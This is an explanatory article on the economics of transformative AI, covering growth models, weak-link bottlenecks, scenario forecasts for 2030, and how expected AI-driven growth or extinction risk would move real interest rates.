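# Economic consequences of transformative AI for growth, interest rates and welfare priorities

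## What sustained fast growth would mean, and how it is measured

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do most or all economically valuable work, with a large and lasting effect on living standards. Economists study it mainly for its possible effect on growth. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year, after inflation, since the 1870s. If machines could do people's work, including inventing better machines, that rate might rise several times over. Most planning about saving, public debt and long-lived public projects assumes no such increase.

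Mainstream economists are now considering this possibility. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement released in July, warns of an economic transformation larger and much quicker than the Industrial Revolution. More than 200 economists signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, though Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Fortune* that the text does not claim to have answers. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, one of the organisers, told the magazine, "We are driving in the fog." The signatures are evidence of concern but do not amount to a forecast.

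The term "transformative AI" came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for systems that bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers often took it to mean something smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. To correct this, Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human wellbeing and power over nature across recorded history. The change that followed the first Industrial Revolution is far larger than any other on the charts, including those around the Black Death and both world wars.

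Economists have since looked for testable definitions. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set a numerical threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as growth in total factor productivity (explained below) of at least three to five times its historical average. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, instead call AI transformative once capital, meaning machines and software, can replace labour closely enough to drive growth on its own. Machines that could do every job would meet the second definition, but might not meet the first for years if firms were slow to buy them or regulators slow to allow them.

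### A higher level or a faster rate

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate lead to very large differences in income over time. The table shows the future income of a person who earns $50,000 today, if that income grows at a constant rate after inflation.

| Growth per year | Years for income to double | Income after 25 years | Multiple of today's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | $82,000 | 1.6 |
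| 10% | 7.3 | $542,000 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 | $35 million | 706 |

The growth in the bottom row is hard to picture, and "income" may not mean the same thing at the end of such a period as at the start. In the most extreme of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), US output is growing 15% a year by 2030, and AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. (That figure is for total output; the table is per person.) Kept up for 25 years, 15% growth would multiply output about 33 times. But the model stops at 2030, so it doesn't show whether growth that fast could last a generation, and the paper attaches no probability to any of the scenarios.

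A level effect makes the economy permanently richer, but growth then returns to its old rate, whereas a growth effect changes the long-run rate. While a level effect is under way, the two look identical because growth is above trend in both cases.

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr take as a reasonable scenario that AI raises annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points for a decade. That would leave the economy about 3% richer than it would otherwise have been, a gain they put at a few thousand dollars per person in 2050. The Stanford growth economist Charles Jones finds a much larger gain in an illustrative calculation described on the blog Conversable Economist. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up about half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19%. Spread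 over twenty years, that would add a little under 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, which would then return to its earlier rate. A permanent rise in growth from 2% to 3% adds only slightly more each year, but it would overtake even an immediate 19% gain in its eighteenth year, and the gap would keep widening for as long as the faster growth lasted.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with three older inventions. The light bulb made work easier and safer, but the extra growth ended once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo produced a series of such gains, because it let factory owners rearrange their buildings and because the dynamo itself kept improving. The compound microscope made research more productive, which raised the yield of later inventions. *Generative AI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) concludes that today's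 AI shows clear signs of resembling both the dynamo and the microscope, and that its effect on productivity should last, though it will take a long time to arrive.

This is less optimistic about growth than it may sound. The historical data already include the dynamo's effects, and growth averaged 2% in the dynamo's century. A series of overlapping level effects can keep growth at its usual rate without raising it.

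Help with research does not guarantee a growth effect either. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, a one-time increase in research leaves the economy with more ideas than it would otherwise have had, but the stock of ideas then returns to its old growth rate. Research input has to keep growing to keep the rate up. If it grows because better AI produces more research, which produces better AI, the rate may itself rise year after year. Economists call this explosive growth, as distinct from growth that is merely fast. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. With a slower acceleration, an economy that grows by 2% this year, 3% next year and one percentage point more each year after that would be about 25 times richer in 25 years, more than twice as rich as one growing at a steady 10%.

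### Two per cent for 150 years

US GDP per person grew by roughly 1.9% a year between 1870 and 2024, according to Wynne and Derr's figures, which amounts to an eighteenfold rise. Depressions and wars caused only temporary departures from this trend. More surprisingly, electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor, the personal computer and the internet all arrived during this period without visibly changing the long-run growth rate.

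Sceptics take this as the best evidence available. Admirers of each of those technologies expected it to remake the economy, and in a sense each did, but growth stayed at 2% a year. Computing is the hardest case for optimists to explain. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide what to compute, and Jones calls slow, essential tasks like this "weak links".

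Optimists cite the same record for two reasons. First, 150 years is a short time. Trammell and Korinek stress that steady growth is an anomaly when seen over many centuries, and the world's growth rate clearly rose with the Industrial Revolution. Second, growth has stayed at two per cent because two opposed trends have balanced. Jones (2025) writes growth as research productivity multiplied by research effort. Research productivity has been falling because new ideas are getting harder to find, and only an ever larger research effort has made up for it. Until now, more effort has meant more people and money. If AI could supply research effort in almost any quantity, growth might speed up.

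In a February 2026 talk, Jones said AI might accelerate growth dramatically, or it might be the latest great idea that keeps growth from slowing down. He calls the second outcome pessimistic but possible.

The 150-year growth record is strong evidence against the claim that a powerful, widely used technology must speed up growth, since half a dozen such technologies did not. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that machines able to do all work, including research, would speed up growth, because every earlier invention automated some tasks and left people to do the rest. The record therefore contains no direct test of this second claim.

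### Productivity, interest rates and bond yields

GDP per person can rise because people work longer hours, have more equipment, or get more out of both. The simplest measure of productivity is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The research organisation RAND divides labour productivity growth into better-skilled labour, more capital per worker, and a remainder called total factor productivity. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) explains that this last measure compares output with capital and labour together. If a bakery hires 10% more bakers, buys 10% more ovens and bakes 10% more bread, its total factor productivity has not changed. If it bakes 15% more bread, the increase beyond 10% came from something other than added labour and capital, perhaps a better recipe or schedule. Statisticians calculate this part by subtracting the contributions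 of labour and capital from output growth, so it also includes measurement errors.

Total factor productivity can be used to convert the "three to five times" definition into a rough growth rate. Suppose capital earns a third of national income, about its present share, and grows in step with output. Output per worker then grows one and a half times as fast as total factor productivity, because better technology also leads to more investment in equipment. Growth of 2% in output per worker therefore corresponds to productivity growth of about 1.3%. Three to five times that is 4% to 6.7%, which implies growth in output per worker of 6% to 10% a year. By this estimate, the minimum growth rate that counts as "transformative" is somewhat below the middle row of the table and well below the bottom one.

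Faster growth should also show up in real interest rates, possibly before it shows up in output, because lenders and borrowers look ahead. The real interest rate is the stated rate minus expected inflation. A bank that lends at 5% while prices rise by 3% gains about 2% in purchasing power. Faster growth pushes the real rate up because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, while firms with profitable machines to build compete for the same funds.

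Much of the evidence on long-term rates comes from bonds. A bond is a promise of fixed future payments, and its yield is the yearly return to a buyer who pays today's price and holds it to the end. Yields rise when prices fall. A bond that pays a single $100 in thirty years yields 2% if it costs $55 and 3% if it costs $41, so a rise of one percentage point in the yield lowers the price by about a quarter. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. An ordinary bond's yield includes compensation for expected inflation. Some governments also sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate that anyone can look up. The American ones are called TIPS.

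### What extra income is worth

Economists represent how well off a person is with a number called utility, and they generally assume that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Under this assumption, an income 706 times larger is not 706 times better. The curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), describes how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. In the standard formula, an extra dollar is worth 1/c^γ to someone whose consumption is c.

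With γ = 1, the logarithmic case, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person whose income has doubled. Every doubling therefore adds the same amount of wellbeing, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much after income doubles. Each doubling then adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, so all later doublings combined can never add more than the first did.

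How to interpret the table depends on which of these two numbers is used. When γ is 1, wellbeing rises in proportion to the number of doublings. Over 25 years, growth of 2%, 10% and 30% brings 0.7, 3.4 and 9.5 doublings, so 30% growth raises wellbeing by nearly three times as much as 10% growth.

When γ is 2, 25 years of growth at 2% delivers 39% of all the wellbeing that extra income could ever add. Over the same period, growth at 10% delivers 91%, and growth at 30% delivers 99.9%. Raising growth from 2% to 10% therefore adds much more wellbeing than raising it from 10% to 30%.

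Economists usually use γ to measure risk aversion as well, since a person who would gain little from a second fortune has little reason to gamble the first. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs faster growth from AI against the chance of human extinction, reports results that are "extremely sensitive" to γ. Evidence about technology cannot settle its value, so people who agree on every forecast may still disagree about how much the forecasts matter.

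The first question is how fast growth could be, and whether it would last or fade, leaving output higher but no longer growing unusually fast. If fast growth is plausible, the next questions are how it would affect interest rates and whether today's bond prices suggest that investors expect it. Another is how much it would benefit the people living through it, since GDP is a poor measure of some things they value and omits others. A large enough gain might take priority over spending on climate, poverty or public health, or it might make some of that spending more urgent, depending on who receives the gain and what risks come with it. Professional forecasters, most of whom have spent their careers in an economy growing about 2% a year, may also have given these possibilities too little weight.

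## Growth models: when automation speeds growth, and by how much

Economists' estimates of how much AI could raise growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to infinite output within six years. Most of these economists use similar equations, and much of the gap comes from the numbers they put into them. In the models, growth speeds up when machines replace workers or researchers, and the weak links described above slow both effects. Growth rates below refer to total output unless marked "per person".

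### Machines that build machines

In today's economy, extra machines add little without extra workers. A building firm that buys a second excavator but hires no second driver gets little more digging done. Because of these diminishing returns, a country that saves and invests more becomes richer but does not grow faster forever. As Trammell and Korinek explain, lasting growth has depended on technology that makes workers more productive, and in rich countries this technology has improved by about 2% a year.

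Now suppose that robots can do everything a worker does, including building robots. The shortage of drivers disappears, and twice as many robots produce twice as much. Output is then proportional to capital, and its growth follows from three numbers:

growth = (saving rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Suppose an economy has $100 of machines, produces $50 of output a year and saves 30% of that output, which adds $15 of new machines. If 5% of the old machines wear out, it loses $5 and ends the year with $110 of machines, so the next year's output is also 10% higher (0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 10%). Growth continues at 10% for as long as the saving rate, output per dollar of machines and the rate of wear stay the same, even without new inventions. If the machines also improve, output per dollar of machines rises and so does the growth rate, which is called explosive growth.

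Replacing workers doesn't guarantee fast growth, though. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the present US economy with a saving rate of 20%, output per unit of capital of 0.4 and depreciation of 5%. These values give growth of 3%, and a robot economy with the same values would also grow at 3%. But if the saving rate rose to 30%, growth in today's economy would rise only temporarily because of diminishing returns, while growth in the robot economy would jump to 7% and stay there. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect rapid growth unless people save almost nothing or robots take very long to reproduce themselves.

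Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about preferences, growth accelerates as long as the machines keep improving, even if people save less because they expect to be rich. The exception is a population whose willingness to postpone consumption falls quickly as it gets richer.

Growth could speed up even if machines only built other machines and people were still needed to produce what consumers buy. How much consumers gain would then depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If σ is one in consumer industries and capital earns a third of their income, a capital stock growing by 10% a year raises consumption by about 3.3% a year. If σ is below one, consumption cannot grow faster in the long run than the productivity of the people who still work in those industries.

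Full automation can happen without a breakthrough that makes robots cheap. If someone can build a machine that does all work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it cheaper than hiring people. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, whether or not current data show signs of it, but they don't estimate when.

The oldest objection to explosive growth is that the earth is finite. Trammell and Korinek add land to the model, as a stand-in for all natural resources, and let it earn a constant 5% of income. Growth then settles at twenty times the rate of technological progress instead of exploding, so 1% progress a year yields 20% growth. With capital's present share of about a third, the same formula gives only 1.5% growth. A resource that nothing could replace would eventually stop growth. But natural resources earn less than 5% of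 income today, with no clear upward trend, and people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, found that people who invoke such limits seldom calculate how much growth the limits would still allow.

### Research that feeds on its own results

The second mechanism works through inventions. Growth economists describe research with an "idea production function", which Korinek and colleagues write in its standard form:

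new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

Research produces new ideas at the rate ν × R^λ × A^φ, where A is the existing stock of ideas, or the level of technology, R is the amount of research, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41% more ideas. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Dividing the rate by A gives the growth rate of technology, ν × R^λ / A^(1−φ). When φ is below one, every advance makes the next percentage gain harder to achieve.

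Korinek and colleagues set λ to one and take 3.1 for 1 − φ from earlier research on US productivity. Each 1% improvement in technology then requires 3.1% more research to keep progress at the same pace. Research effort has so far grown fast enough to do this.

AI could also meet it by making research input depend on technology itself. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology makes k% more research available, because better AI does more of the work. The feedback outweighs the drag if λ × k is greater than 1 − φ. With the values above, k would have to exceed 3.1. Below that threshold, automated research brings a burst of progress that fades unless something else keeps research growing. Above it, every advance makes the next come sooner, and the equations produce infinite output at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the date is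 best read as the point by which something left out of the model must have begun to limit growth.

The date of the singularity depends heavily on the initial growth rate. If technology initially grows at a rate g, and its growth rate rises by half a percent for each 1% of progress, the singularity arrives after 2/g years. That is 200 years for an economy whose productivity initially grows by 1% a year, and four years for a technology that initially improves by 50% a year. Models that start with AI software therefore tend to produce faster explosions than models that start with the whole economy, even when the feedback is equally strong.

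Software research alone may not reach the threshold. If engineers double the efficiency of an AI system, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it, which by itself makes k equal to one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several feedback loops together. Progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

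In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years if machines do all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result, provided machines take over tasks quickly enough.

The result depends heavily on that proviso and on the word "all". AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research, but the six years begin only once people are no longer needed for any of the software part. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about how much automating research would raise growth if people still did the production. They think growth could speed up if a great many machines can usefully work on research side by side, but that it could also stay bounded. They consider automating production the more dependable route to rapid growth, and think automating research would speed the transition.

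### The arithmetic of weak links

Both mechanisms are strongest when machines take over every essential task. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) considers what happens when some essential tasks are not automated. It draws on the economist William Baumol's observation that as factories became more productive, services that did not, such as live music, grew relatively more expensive. Essential tasks that are slow to improve end up determining how fast the whole economy grows.

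Whether the remaining tasks limit output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is one or more, an unlimited supply of any single task makes output infinite, because it can make up for a shortage of the others. If σ is below one, every task is essential. For this case, Jones and Tonetti show that when a group of tasks that now earns a share s of income becomes free and unlimited, output is multiplied by (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)). The table shows this multiple for three values of s.

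| σ | 2% of the economy becomes free | 30% becomes free | 95% becomes free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times today's output | 1.17 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.43 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 2.9 times | 8,000 times |

Software earns about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. The 19% gain from free cognitive labour mentioned earlier also fits the formula, if half of the economy becomes free and σ is 0.2. With σ at 0.5, the same event would double output, though this gain, like the others, would raise the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate.

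The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out the gain from workers who lose their jobs to free machines and move into the tasks that remain bottlenecks. If a third of the economy became free with σ at 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19%. If all the labor and capital released moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as what was already there, the gain would be nearly 80%. Retraining takes time, so the gain in the first few years would probably be closer to 19%.

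Evidence that σ is below one comes mainly from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ for individual tasks must be lower still, because these studies also capture firms' ability to reassign a task from people to machines. Spending on computers also suggests that σ is low. The share of US business income that goes to computing equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, despite the enormous rise in computing power. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen as the price of computing collapsed.

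### Past automation, extended forward

Jones and Tonetti build a model with both the feedback and the brake. Production consists of a fixed set of tasks that either people or machines can do, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, firms switch one task after another to them. The switch brings no immediate gain, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have.

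To apply this to history, the researchers needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each industry, at least 100 tasks that it has needed since 1950 or earlier and that people could in principle perform. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, firms automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

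Combining these figures with official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. Better machines for tasks already automated would have added little, because the tasks left to people would have limited overall growth.

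Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". In their own checks, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1 if the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported. The minimum gap across the industries they studied also fell between drafts, from 5 points in January to 3 in March. In a February talk at Princeton, they attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's summary, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

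To model the future, they add an idea production function in which research uses the same automated tasks as the rest of the economy. Automation raises output, more output funds more research, and research makes further automation worthwhile. They run this model twice.

In the first run, machines across the economy keep improving at their historical pace. Growth per person rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the second run, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth per person passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks must always be done by people. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth in both runs eventually falls back to the rate at which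 people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

The second run starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are better counted from when machines across the whole economy begin to improve that fast, which they have not yet done.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ (capital phi). Roughly, it is 0.5% plus the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), all divided by the economy's initial growth of 3%. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. Φ is about 2 in the computer run and 0.95 in the historical run. Just under the threshold, small errors in Φ greatly change the long-run result. With the population growing by 1% a year, growth per person eventually settles at 19% a year if Φ is 0.95, and at 9% if Φ is 0.9. So even the pessimistic-looking historical run eventually leads to extraordinary growth, though too slowly to make much difference to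 anyone now alive.

Jones's slides from May 2026 show a later version of the model with faster growth. In the historical run, growth rises gradually from 2.0% to 3.0%. In the computer run, now labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere", it starts at 4.7% and reaches 7.3% and then 13%. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, dates the 13% to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2 in this version. A lower σ strengthens the brake on growth, so other changes must account for the increase.

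Some readers consider only the slower run from this work. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an article in which Jones explains the weak-links argument. That conclusion follows if automation continues at its historical pace. Weak links alone don't imply it, because the run that reaches 13% by 2040 also includes them.

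### Do the last tasks really take decades?

Critics of the model mostly accept that weak links exist. They doubt that the links will stay weak for so long.

The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. It contends that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, but that the effect was still too small to appear in Jones and Tonetti's automation data, which end between 2017 and 2023. The main evidence for this view is that the tasks AI can complete have steadily grown longer, as measured by the testing organisation METR. The blog expects general-purpose robots to match ordinary workers around 2030. After that, σ would hardly matter for labour, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply.

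In the model, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. To bring that down to 1% by 2030, firms would have to automate about a third of the remaining human tasks every year. The average in the computer industry, which along with software was the fastest that Jones and Tonetti studied, was about 4%. METR's measurements concern work done on computers, and the blog simply asserts that the pattern carries over to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that will need people for decades include calming a dementia patient through the night and rewiring an old building. Progress in writing software is weak evidence about either task, but much better evidence about the cognitive half of the economy, where a long data series that ends in 2023 is little guide to what AI systems can do now.

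Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises different objections, which concern the model's structure. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines on all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors seek profit, which they find in bottlenecks. Jones makes part of this argument himself when he says that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. If those returns attract research to the weakest links, those links should improve faster than the model allows.

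Coey also notes that the model cannot represent AI improving itself, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers, unlike the human workforce, could grow with investment. Both omissions make growth in the model slower. The model by Davidson and colleagues centres on these two mechanisms, which helps explain why it gives six years and this one several decades.

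Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Research directed at bottlenecks would speed up automation, but how much depends on whether more funding would produce progress on those tasks. Hospitals and care homes, for example, have had good reasons to automate night care for decades, yet it still depends on staff. Jones holds that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are gone, and both critics accept this but dispute when it will happen.

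### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios in September 2026 that end in 2030, which lets them leave out the question of the last tasks. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62% of American workers. Builders and electricians keep all their tasks. The model sets σ at 0.5. The scenarios differ in what AI can do by 2030, how widely people use it, and how often it replaces a worker.

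| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
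| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, total factor productivity in the model grows by 1% a year, so only the extreme scenario passes the "three to five times" threshold for transformative AI. The substantial scenario's 5.4% growth would still exceed the 4.7% reached in the best year of the 1990s internet boom.

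The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no help from automated research. AI makes the economy larger, and a larger economy spends more on research, but new ideas accumulate slowly. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues note that their model leaves out any feedback from research to AI, so this figure is probably too low. They instead include the gains from self-improving AI in their assumptions about what AI can do.

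Most of the growth comes from machines replacing workers and from the investment that follows. Total factor productivity ends up 13% above its path without AI, and the capital stock 56% above. Investors would have to supply this extra capital within a few years. The authors assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% increase in the rent that capital earns. They acknowledge that this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. But much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. If the capital stock responds less than the authors assume, the scenario's growth is too high.

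The extreme scenario can reach 15% growth in an economy full of weak links because a large level effect occurs within about four years. AI in this scenario already performs 30% of the tasks that people did before, and it cannot go beyond the 62% that are cognitive. After that, growth would have to slow unless robots took over physical work or research feedback became much stronger.

### How a forecast came to be so small

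The best-known low estimate, now mainly of historical interest, is a 2024 calculation by Daron Acemoglu of MIT that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and arrived at 0.7 points. Jones and Tonetti report both figures.

Acemoglu's method rests on Hulten's theorem, a standard result about adding up many small improvements. If a task becomes cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by the cost reduction multiplied by the task's share of total spending. To estimate the effect of AI, economists multiply labour's share of income, the fraction of tasks that AI can affect, the fraction of cases in which firms actually use it, and the average saving. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, whose result is only slightly higher than Acemoglu's, this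 gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0072, or about 0.7%. The total is small because it is the product of four fractions, and spread over ten years it would come to 0.07 percentage points a year.

The same multiplication with the extreme scenario's assumptions gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, twenty times as much. The answer is small when AI can do few tasks and firms seldom use it, not because the method is biased towards small answers. Estimates from 2024 reflected what AI could do at the time. On its own, the method also leaves out the extra investment that cheaper tasks attract, any effect on research, and any task that AI learns to do later. Acemoglu's figure was thus a reasonable estimate of what a fixed set of AI uses would save, but it isn't a forecast for AI in general, although some people quote it as one.

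### Conditions and parameters

The models show what faster growth would require. Output grows in proportion to capital only if machines can reproduce themselves without human help. Research feedback leads to explosive growth only if it outpaces the rising difficulty of discovery. If σ is below one, neither mechanism raises growth much while people must still do essential work in which productivity improves slowly. Someone who expects 30% growth by 2040 and someone who expects 2.5% can both accept these conditions.

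Economists cannot settle their disagreement within the models, because the deciding parameters describe machines that nobody has built. The estimate of 3.1 for the drag on research comes from a period when people did the research. Coey suggests that AI may change the exponents by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which is plausible, but the evidence so far is anecdotal. Estimates of σ describe firms choosing between workers and the machines of their day. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and mention estimates above one, and the table above shows how much even a move from 0.5 to 0.75 matters. For the robot economy, no self-reproducing factory exists, so nobody knows how much one would produce per dollar of equipment.

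The rate at which machines take over human tasks is easier to observe. Jones and Tonetti's series could be extended beyond 2023 with the same method, preferably with a better check on ChatGPT's judgement. A rate that stayed near 1.7% a year would support the slow run, and one well above the computer industry's 4% would mean that even the fast run was too slow.

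## Asset-pricing theory: how expected growth moves interest rates

Growth models describe an economy that has already begun to speed up, but interest rates could move years earlier. Asset-pricing theory explains what a future payment is worth today. Its standard form predicts that people who expected 10% growth would lend only at real rates several times higher than today's. Some newer models predict that rates would hardly move or would fall.

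Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between two rates. The safe rate is the real return on a loan that repays a promised amount whatever happens, and an inflation-linked government bond pays close to it. The return on capital is what the owners of machines, buildings and company shares earn, which is not guaranteed. The two rates are equal in a simple model without risk, since nobody would lend at 3% if a machine were certain to earn 10%, but they diverge in several models of AI.

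### Why people who expect to be richer save less

Someone who spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $55,000 next year expects to be better off then and to need an extra dollar less. With γ at 1, an extra dollar next year is worth 50/55 as much to her as one today, or about 91 cents, so she will lend a dollar only if she gets at least $1.10 back. With γ at 2, next year's dollar is worth about 83 cents to her, and she needs at least $1.21 back.

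A person who expects to be richer can borrow against that future income, but a whole economy cannot, because every loan requires a lender. If everyone expects to be 10% richer next year and the interest rate is still 3%, almost everyone wants to borrow and almost nobody wants to lend. The rate then rises until people want to spend no more than the economy can supply.

In symbols, let c₀ be a person's consumption this year and c₁ next year. Saving is worthwhile up to the point where

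1/c₀^γ = e^(r − ρ − m) × the average of 1/c₁^γ

The left side is the utility she loses by saving one more dollar. The right side is the utility she expects to gain. The dollar grows at the real interest rate r, but she marks down later wellbeing at the rate ρ merely because it is later, and there is a yearly probability m that a catastrophe leaves nobody to enjoy it. She has to average over c₁ because she doesn't know what it will be. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation s, the average has an exact solution, and the condition becomes

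r = ρ + m + γg − ½γ²s²

If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk, the safe rate is 3% when growth is 2% and 11% when growth is 10%. If γ is 2, the safe rates at those growth rates are 5% and 21%.

The last term lowers the rate. A loss of $10,000 hurts more than a gain of $10,000 helps, so people who are unsure of their future income save more as a precaution. In ordinary times the effect is small. With s at 2% and γ at 2, it lowers the rate by 0.08 percentage points. AI could make it much larger. Suppose people come to expect g of 4% instead of 2%, but also think that s has risen from 2% to 20%, because AI might enrich them or take away their livelihood. With γ at 2 and ρ at 1%, the safe rate falls from 4.9% to 1%, even though average consumption grows by about 6% a year, pulled up by the luckiest outcomes. With γ at 1, the effects of higher g and higher s almost exactly cancel.

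Growth and interest rates must satisfy the formula together, but it doesn't imply that one causes the other. In the robot economy described earlier, $100 of machines makes $50 of output a year with no workers to pay and loses $5 to wear, so its owners earn 45%. A 45% return and 10% growth satisfy the formula only if γ is about 4.4. If γ were 1, people would save far more than the 30% assumed there at that return, and the economy would grow much faster. Interest rates in an automated economy could therefore be well above its growth rate.

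Firms competing for funds can also push rates up, but Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that this effect can reverse when firms cannot undo an investment and its payoff is uncertain, because they may respond to good news about future productivity by waiting to invest.

### Growth and extinction push the same way

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this theory to AI in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) divides transformative AI into two cases. Aligned AI, which does what people want, raises the growth of world output above 30% a year. Unaligned AI, which pursues other goals, causes human extinction. People who expect either outcome save less today, because they expect to be too rich to need their savings or dead before they can spend them. This reduction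 in saving raises long-term real interest rates.

They have since revised the paper, most recently in June 2026. The central claim is unchanged in Christensen and Rudebusch's (2026) summary of the new version. Christensen and Rudebusch add that Federal Reserve policymakers are now debating how AI will affect the neutral rate, the short-term real rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

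With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 1% per person gives a real interest rate of 2%, which Chow and colleagues consider close to rates in rich countries. Growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. Economists usually set γ between 0.5 and 5, so 10% growth could mean a rate from 6% to 51%, which makes the size of the effect much less certain than its direction under this theory.

Chow and colleagues then test whether higher expected growth still raises interest rates in more realistic models. Workers who cannot insure themselves against losing their jobs save more, which lowers the rate, but in the benchmark case each extra percentage point of growth still raises it by as much as before. In an overlapping-generations model with γ = 1, an extra percentage point of growth raises the rate by one percentage point. Rates still respond even if households don't think ahead at all, as long as investors in financial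 markets do.

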